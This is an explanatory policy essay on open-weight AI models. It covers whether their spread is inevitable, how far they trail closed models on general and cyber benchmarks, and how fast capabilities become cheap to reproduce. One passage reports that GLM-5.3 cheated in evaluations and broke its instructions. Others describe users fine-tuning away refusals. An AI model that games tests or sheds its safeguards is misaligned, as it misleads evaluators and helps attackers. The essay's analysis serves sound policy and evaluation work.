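# Is the spread of open-weight AI models inevitable, and what should policy do about it?

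## What open-weight models are and what is said to be inevitable

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the models under debate are large language models, which produce text and computer code in reply to written requests and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. Companies in China, the United States and France publish open-weight models, and researchers, firms and hobbyists around the world build on them. Criminals can also download them for help breaking into computer networks. A common argument in the policy debate is that these models will keep spreading and improving whatever any single government does, so the world will have to live with the risks. This argument combines several claims, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

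### Weights, and what people do with them

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model's predictions fit its training data. Training is expensive, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with over 100 expert contributors, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), which is small enough to fit on one ordinary hard drive.

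Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data to change its behaviour. A developer might adapt a general model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Distillation means collecting a model's answers to many questions and training another, usually weaker, model to imitate them. This doesn't require the first model's weights, so developers can distil a closed model as long as its owner doesn't block their questions. Distillation therefore gives developers who are behind a way to catch up even when the leading developers publish nothing.

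A closed model is one that people outside the company can use only through the developer's service, if at all. Bengio and colleagues describe several levels of access. Some companies let nobody outside use a model, some offer a chat application, some sell access through a programming interface, and some let customers fine-tune the model through that interface. In every case the developer keeps the weights, can monitor use, and can cut off a customer.

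"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight", though many writers use the two interchangeably. In software, open source implies a licence with few restrictions and full access to the code. Most developers who publish weights withhold their training data and training code, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without them. Some developers also restrict use. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, a business that sells access to models and whose group's revenue has passed $20 million in twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling the model "open weight".

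The distinction matters less for misuse than one might expect. The weights alone are enough to repurpose a model, and licences restrain only people who respect them. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

### Why publishing weights is a special decision

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order covering two closed models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, an essay from a US think tank that opposes such restrictions. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* also reports the order. Once Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, no official anywhere could have taken that model offline. Bengio and colleagues' central point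 about open release is that nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish, can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run it or upload it elsewhere. The publisher of an open-weight model also can't install a fix for everybody at once, as the owner of a closed model can, and can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch.

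Publishing a model's weights also lets users remove its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A user with the weights can delete the filters, or fine-tune the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or motive to do this, but worry about the determined few. R Street Institute reports that after the Chinese company Zhipu published its GLM 5.2 model in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to strip its safety controls. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through fine-tuning that looked harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

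Finally, the developer cannot see what people do with the model. A copy on a user's own machine sends nothing back, and Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that for this reason no central source of data shows how far open models have spread. The same privacy that makes misuse harder to detect lets a hospital keep patient records off other people's servers. Private use is harder with the largest models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that fill AI data centres. Few individuals own that many, so most will rent access from a hosting company, which can keep records.

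Closed models stay controllable only while their weights stay secret. Anyone who stole the weights of a leading closed model would have something much like an open-weight model, and probably a more capable one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3

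Meta's Llama 2, published in 2023, gave outsiders a capable language model to build on. Many Chinese laboratories started from Meta's Llama models and their architecture. In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that the release shocked investors and led to the chip maker Nvidia suffering the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock-market history.

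OpenAI followed in August 2025 with two gpt-oss models, its first open weights since GPT-2 in 2019, but American developers still trailed Chinese ones. By 4 December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 open models from five Chinese laboratories scoring above the larger gpt-oss model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between answers. They warn that developers can game such leaderboards.

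Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. By the company's account, it is the first open model of its size but still trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and cites a British government estimate that the leading ones trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability. The shift from Meta to Moonshot explains much of the fatalism in Washington, because in 2023 the American government could at least have asked an American company to stop releasing weights.

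### The argument in steps

Set out plainly, the argument runs:

1. Open-weight models keep catching up with closed ones.
2. No policy available to a government stops this.
3. Governments must therefore accept the risk.

The R Street Institute states the second step directly, saying there is "no feasible way to shut down open-source development". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, whose author says he is neutral, gives the supporters' slogan as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". A comparison with nuclear weapons gives this step some support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical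 bottleneck that doesn't exist for a file of weights once it is public.

Some opponents of restriction do not rely on the argument that the spread of open-weight models is inevitable. The Cato Institute holds that limits on open models would harm innovation and liberty more than the models harm security. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) values open weights because they make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. These claims about harms and benefits would apply even if a ban were easy to enforce. The inevitability argument differs because it implies that policymakers have no harms and benefits to weigh.

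The chronology supports the first step for published products, but it leaves out the models that leading companies use internally and have not released. In the forum post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that these internal models are far ahead of open-weight models and that the gap is probably widening. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. Comparisons between released products can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

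The second step has some support. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) agree in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. But "no policy" is too strong, because the supply of the strongest open weights depends on a limited number of companies and the governments that regulate them. Beijing has drafted export controls that would cover some model weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's author expects governments to ban open-weight AI in a panic after the first serious disaster. If that is right, governments can restrict the spread of new models but have so far chosen not to.

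### Three claims in one word

"Inevitable" can mean that some capable models will be open, that the best models will be open, or that any given capability, once one model has it, will eventually be available to anyone.

The last of these rests on a distinction that the policy researcher Helen Toner treats as central in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She separates the frontier, which is the set of most capable models at a given time, from a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid or make a known pathogen. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while the cost of matching a level that somebody has already reached falls fast. A government that wants to know how near the leading companies are to human-level AI can watch a few enormous computing clusters. One that fears a particular kind of attack has to worry about a threshold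 that ever cheaper models will cross. Toner notes the objection that defenders with frontier models can always outmatch attackers with older ones. She thinks this works to some extent in some cases.

Kimi K3 shows that one of the three claims can be true while another is false. On the day Moonshot released the weights, K3 was a capable open model, but the best model was still closed. Whether K3's abilities were within reach depended on who wanted to use them. A company with a rack of 64 accelerators could run it, but a student with a laptop could not, and neither could have trained it from scratch.

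If Moonshot and all its rivals had kept models of K3's rank closed, K3's abilities might still have reached everyone some years later, once training a model to that level became cheap. If K3 had instead beaten every closed model in the world, the best model would have been open, but the student with the laptop would have been no better off that day.

The example also shows the difference between two events that people often confuse. A rich developer can publish a model's weights, which gives many people a capability at once and depends on a decision by a few people. Or the cost of training can fall until a modest group can build the capability itself, without anyone's permission. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later, but this describes what people can run, which includes much that they could never have trained.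 Confusing the two events leads some people to conclude wrongly that withholding weights today is pointless because everyone will eventually be able to build the model, and others that a capability is safely contained because nobody has published the weights.

"In time" is also vague. Without a date, the claim about fixed capabilities is nearly impossible to refute and not much use for planning, because two years and fifteen years call for quite different policies.

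### Why acceptance does not follow

The third step does not follow from the first two, even if both are entirely true. Building codes save lives even though nobody can prevent earthquakes. Toner makes this complaint about opponents of restriction who show that control would be draconian and would fail, then stop there, even though the danger they started from remains.

A government that cannot prevent a capability from spreading may still delay it. Astral Codex Ten puts the closed models' lead at about six months. The essay argues that closed AI systems, if they reliably act as people intend, would have those six months to warn of the danger that open models might turn against people, and to prepare for it. Toner proposes using that interval to build defences. The delay helps only if people use it well, and six months is a short time to rebuild a water company's security.

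Policy may also make the spread less harmful. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release models in tiers, with more openness where they have demonstrated safety. Bernardi and colleagues take a given level of spread as settled and ask how society can reduce the resulting damage. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* combines the two approaches, with stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and agreed thresholds for open release.

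Another option is to wait, as Astral Codex Ten recommends. It predicts that the first AI-assisted attacks will be small, that the public will then demand action, and that campaigners who push for a ban beforehand will waste their influence. The plan works only if the first serious attack is survivable and comes early enough. Astral Codex Ten concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small one may not come first. A ban passed after a disaster could stop the next release, but the model used in the attack would still be on thousands of hard drives.

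### What a policymaker has to decide

The questions build on one another, so the order matters.

1. Which capability is the concern, stated as a fixed level and not as "the most advanced AI"?
2. How long after a closed model first shows that capability does an open-weight model match it?
3. When will training a model to that level become cheap enough for the people who might misuse it?
4. Will the developers who now publish the strongest weights go on doing so?
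5. At what point in the chain, from chips to hosting sites, could a restriction work, and how many months would it buy?
6. What would one more release add to what attackers can already get?
7. Should the developer withhold the model, give defenders a head start, or publish it?
8. If the developer publishes, which safeguards will survive fine-tuning by a determined user?
9. Which defences against cyber-attack and biological attack can be ready before the capability is widespread, and who will pay for them?

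## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

The release lag is the time between a closed model first showing a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and seven months. They differ partly because open-weight models are closer to the frontier in some skills than in others, and partly because researchers measure the lag differently.

### How to compute a lag

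The basic calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a measure, such as a benchmark score or an index that combines many benchmarks.
2. Pick a score and find the date on which the first closed model reached it.
3. Find the date on which the first open-weight model reached it.
4. Subtract one date from the other, repeat for other scores, and average the results.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, does the subtraction with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of difficult benchmarks. GLM-5.2, the June 2026 model from Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai), scored 51. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June the closed Claude Fable 5 stood at 60. The figure of 3.4 months is therefore the age of the closed model that GLM-5.2 had caught up with. It doesn't tell anyone how long Z.ai will need to reach Fable 5.

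The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match, because scores have error bars. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability published by the research institute Epoch AI. That put it between GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. If Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model past 151.6, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. But the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so it may have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model. Counting a statistical tie as a match therefore gives a shorter lag.

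### Epoch's three months and four months

Epoch AI's main estimate counts a statistical tie as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test for significance, Epoch resampled the benchmark scores at random many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these samples. The average lag was four months.

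This rule is generous because an open-weight model that loses 19 out of 20 comparisons still counts as level. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. For planning, four to six months is a better summary of this work than four.

Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months and about 7 index points from January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 gap is 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The lag may have grown a little, but five months of data with a handful of important releases are weak evidence of a trend.

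The lag has also varied widely around the three-month average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, an independent benchmark, more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1 four months later, but R1 did not fully catch up with o1 on WeirdML.

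Epoch's day-by-day method also tends to give a larger average lag than comparing release dates, even for the same models. Until someone publishes a better open-weight model, the lag grows by one day every day, and Epoch's average includes this waiting time. A comparison of release dates leaves it out because it measures each open-weight model only when it is newest.

### Cyber capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. AISI then published its own measurement of the gap in hacking skills in July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

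AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, reverse engineering and finding flaws in websites. Eighteen suit a technically minded person with little security knowledge, and eight call for a specialist with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

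The other kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into by itself. In the range called The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older.

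AISI's headline figure of four to seven months understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks. On this range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model for hacking even when it was new, so the lag must be more than seven months. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. A model that stalls may also struggle to sustain a long plan rather than lack the hacking skill for a particular step.

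The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, measured the same model separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a statistical model borrowed from the marking of human exams. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI fitted the overall scale with 35 models and 15 benchmarks, using a method that can compare models that took somewhat different tests. But a single ability number assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. CAISI partly deals with this by fitting cyber capability separately.

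GLM-5.2 therefore has at least five published lags.

| Measure | Closed model it matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| Combined cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Combined general benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | AISI |

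The cyber estimates for other models are similar. A study that graded hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals put the older GLM-5 at 5.7 months behind, according to a newsletter summary on 4o4-ai. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at 6–7 months behind on Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks.

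AISI believes the gap has narrowed since January to September 2025, when the open-weight models it tested trailed by six to ten months. That comparison may already be out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat them. Barry's longer figure for GLM-5.3 is consistent with the lag having grown after April, but it comes from a different index, so it can't confirm this.

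### How the number misleads

Many benchmarks are now so easy that they no longer separate the leading models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI found little lag, scoring GLM-5.2 at 98.6%, Opus 4.8 at 97.1% and GPT-5.5 at 100%. The lag was much larger on PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and has to pass hidden tests. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

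Developers can also train their models towards public tests, deliberately or not. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and thinks this may make its own estimate of the gap too low. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private one. Training to the test probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because CAISI also found GLM-5.2 twelve points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software repairs.

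The software and settings around a model also affect its scores. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers with enough time could do that tuning themselves.

Runs with the same token limit can also differ widely in cost. AISI estimates that a full run on the 32-step range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek around 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help a great deal if DeepSeek fails at random, but hardly at all if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

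Cheating can also inflate test scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete multistage attacks, but that the model broke its instructions in separate evaluations. An evaluator who checks only the final answer will overrate such a model. Closed models may cheat too, so cheating could make the measured lag either too small or too large.

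Laboratory networks are easier targets than most real ones. AISI's ranges have lacked active defenders, and setting off an alarm doesn't count against a model. If open-weight models set off more alarms than closed ones, they might complete these simulations only a few months after closed models do, but take much longer to catch up in attacks on a company that monitors its network.

In another respect, the tests understate what attackers can already do. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public uses those models with the safeguards on. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals. The most capable model that will help a criminal may therefore be an open-weight one, even when it is six months behind the closed models.

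Average scores can also mislead, because harm may depend on one skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, where a model starts from a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and tries to build an attack from it. Models earn partial credit for intermediate stages such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which suggests steady progress towards the frontier. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 on average. Conversely, a model with a mediocre average might be excellent at the one skill a government fears.

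A small gap in scores doesn't show that an open model is only a short time behind. The testing company Vals found that DeepSeek's open-weight model completed 73% of tasks on two simulated company networks, against 81% for OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model, according to the Russian technology site The Geek (*DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*). The models were following multistep instructions, which is easier than planning an attack. Measuring the lag would require knowing when a closed model first scored 73%.

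Finally, all these estimates leave out models that closed developers have not yet shown to outsiders. If a company uses a model internally for three months before showing it to anyone else, the true lag is three months longer than the estimate. This matters less to defenders outside the company, because they can't use the model to prepare until they have access to it.

### Did older open models already match Mythos Preview?

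The security firms Vidoc and Aisle have claimed that older open models could reproduce vulnerability findings that had made Mythos Preview famous. Taken at face value, this would mean a lag of zero or less, but the strength of that evidence depends on what help the models had.

Finding a flaw in a large program is mostly a search problem. The program may have millions of lines, nearly all of them harmless, and the searcher doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Once somebody has published the flaw, a tester can cut out the relevant function, show it to a weaker model and ask what is wrong. A correct answer shows that the model can recognize the flaw when shown the function, but not that it would have picked out that function unaided, or that it wouldn't have reported the same flaw in a thousand sound ones.

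A fair repeat of the Mythos Preview work would give the older model the whole program, no hints and a stated budget. It would also test the model on repaired versions of the code and count false alarms. The flaw should be too recent to have appeared in the model's training data. A firm that automatically breaks the program into pieces and sends every piece to a cheap model comes closer to this standard than one that picks the right piece by hand. The result then depends partly on the firm's software, but attackers can write such software too.

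Finding a flaw is also only one part of an attack. ExploitBench gives each model the vulnerable program and the official fix, so the model doesn't have to search for the flaw, yet Kimi K3 still produced no complete exploit. GLM-5.3 did better with similar help. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Software makers publish security fixes all the time, and these can make a weaker model dangerous. The claims by Vidoc and Aisle are best read as evidence about how well models recognise known kinds of flaw, not as a measurement of the release lag.

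### A prediction to check

The 32-step range can be used to test the lag estimates. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and repeats this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one would match this result between August and November 2026.

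By the loosest standard, an open model matched the closed ones early. UK AISI and CAISI announced on 23 July that Kimi K3 had finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts, and Moonshot published the weights four days later. The lag was less than four months. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network. An organisation with such systems that planned to be ready by November would not have been ready when the weights were released.

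Ten runs are too few to tell whether one success in ten matches three in ten. If Kimi K3's real success rate were 30%, it would still manage one success or none in about 15% of ten-run tests. If the rate were only 5%, it would manage at least one success in about 40% of them. Average progress is more informative. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Those American models had improved since April and were finishing the range in 6 or 7 attempts out of 10.

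GLM-5.3 was the main candidate for a firmer match inside the predicted window. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it directly with Mythos Preview and write that both models are strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this subject.

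Barry's estimate is more modest. Six to seven months before August is January or February, which would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models that came before Mythos Preview. Both accounts may be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work less often or on easier targets. But neither gives a count of finished runs on the 32-step range, so they don't confirm that an open-weight model reached 3 in 10 by November.

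Closed models are now being tested on a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the range still had no human or AI defenders responding to the attack, and that a mistake in its router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

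Counting the same lag from that report predicts an open-weight solution between April and July 2027, or sooner if we count from when OpenAI finished the first of the two models. To get a clearer answer than the 32-step range gave, AISI would need to decide beforehand how many runs to allow and how many successes count as a match. It would also have to repair the router in a way that keeps the old and new results comparable.

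## Estimating how soon a known capability becomes cheap to reproduce

The release lag describes developers with large budgets. A group with $1 million has to wait much longer, until training a model to the level it wants costs that little. For a model that first cost $100 million, common estimates of the wait range from 20 months to a little over four years, and each is very uncertain.

### Why the same ability keeps getting cheaper

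Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the cost of training into two conversions. Money buys computation at a rate that depends on chips, and computation becomes performance at a rate that depends on algorithms. In symbols,

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts it into computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance p. Both conversions improve over time, so the same performance needs less money.

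Two examples show how quickly the cost can fall. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, falling by a factor of nearly four each year. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which means the cost fell by a factor of just over three each year.

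Cheaper chips account for the smaller part of the fall in cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives estimated yearly gains of about 1.3x in computation per dollar and about 3x from algorithms. The figure for algorithms usually includes better data. Developers once trained on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily and add text written by other models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho suggests that better data may explain most of the gain.

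Distillation can save even more computation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the computation, not counting the computation used to train the teacher. Because distillation requires an existing stronger model, it does little to advance the frontier and helps followers much more than leaders.

Two other changes let a cheaper model do the same job. The model can use more computation on each task, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, and better software around it can split up the task, run tools and check the results. An attacker may be able to afford the extra attempts. One study cited in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* put the cost of getting a language model to produce a working software exploit at about $24. Better software can also make a model more dangerous years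 after its release, without retraining.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of these savings. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets more performance for the money they already spend (the performance effect).

They illustrate both effects with a company that has a vast budget, a firm with a moderate one, and an individual. "Capability X" appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. At first nobody can reach it. As efficiency improves, the company reaches it first, then the firm, and later the individual. By then the company has abilities that neither the firm nor the individual can afford.

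This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, but the leaders' budgets have grown quickly. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation used for the largest models grows about 5x a year. The leaders use their efficiency gains, and a great deal of new money, to build better models, so the most advanced models keep getting more expensive.

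Efficiency gains may also reach small groups late. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think new methods increasingly spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs.

Some dangerous abilities may be cheap to develop from the start. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's training computation, and that similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons. A forecast based on the cost of large language models would miss such abilities.

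### Turning a rate into a date

If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it has fallen from C₀ to C₀/gᵗ. Setting this equal to a smaller budget C₁ and solving for t gives

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(g).

Three published estimates give values for g. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate that people usually round to 3x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, has a central estimate of 6x. The December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a median of 16x. The table shows the wait at each of four budgets if the capability first cost $100 million.

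| Yearly factor | Source | $50 million | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 8 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6x | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 5 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16x | MIRI | 3 months | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

These rates are for computation, not dollars. If chips also become 1.3x cheaper each year, the two factors multiply. The wait for the $1 million group then falls from 4.2 to 3.4 years at the slowest rate and from 1.7 to 1.5 years at the fastest.

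The formula covers only the final training run, but a developer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A follower can skip some of the failed experiments, but a group with a total budget of $1 million will still have to wait longer than the table shows.

### Why the rates differ

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analyzed over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict text. They considered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A fall in cost from $100 million to $1 million takes between six and seven halvings, so even within this interval it could take anywhere from under three years to nearly eight.

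Ho, Denain and colleagues wanted to measure practical abilities, so they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model's ability C depends on its training computation F as

C = k log(F) + b,

where k is how much ability extra computation buys and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of one generation share a recipe and differ mainly in computation. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly saving is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

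The estimate therefore depends heavily on twelve Llama models. If extra computation adds little ability, better methods must explain more of the progress, so a small k implies that methods are improving at a high rate. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Across the three generations, the plausible range is 1x to 50x. At 1x costs never fall, and at 50x the group with $1 million has to wait 14 months to reproduce the capability.

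MIRI used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less computation than any before them. In the median line, the computation needed fell by 16x a year. A weighted average gave 57x, rounded to 60x in the paper's title, but it depends heavily on a few extreme results, including one line that fell by nearly 30,000x a year.

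MIRI's rate is higher partly because it includes distilled models, which Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude, and partly because it includes gains from later stages of training. MIRI is right to count distillation when the question is about misuse, because someone trying to copy a capability will use any help available. The 6x figure is a better guide if followers can't learn from stronger models.

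Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Epoch paper, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven MIRI's result. He withdrew this objection after a rerun without them left the median at 16x. He still thinks the method overstates progress, because newer models may have had more training aimed at the tests and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Shah agrees, though, that 3x is too low an estimate for catching up to a known capability. He and MIRI's author also made similar forecasts for the year to September 2026, roughly 13x and 20x respectively. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so checking these forecasts would require running the old tests again.

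Efficiency gains may also be smaller for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older networks with modern ones and finds that, at 10¹⁶ operations, total algorithmic progress may be only 20x, less than the progress in chips over the same period. According to Ho, extrapolating the results to 10²³ operations implies gains of 2.23x a year. GPT-4's training run was the first to pass 10²⁵ operations, so $1 million at 2023 prices would buy very roughly 10²³. At 2.23x a year, the $1 million group would wait almost six years. This is weak evidence for a slow rate, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and left out later stages of training.

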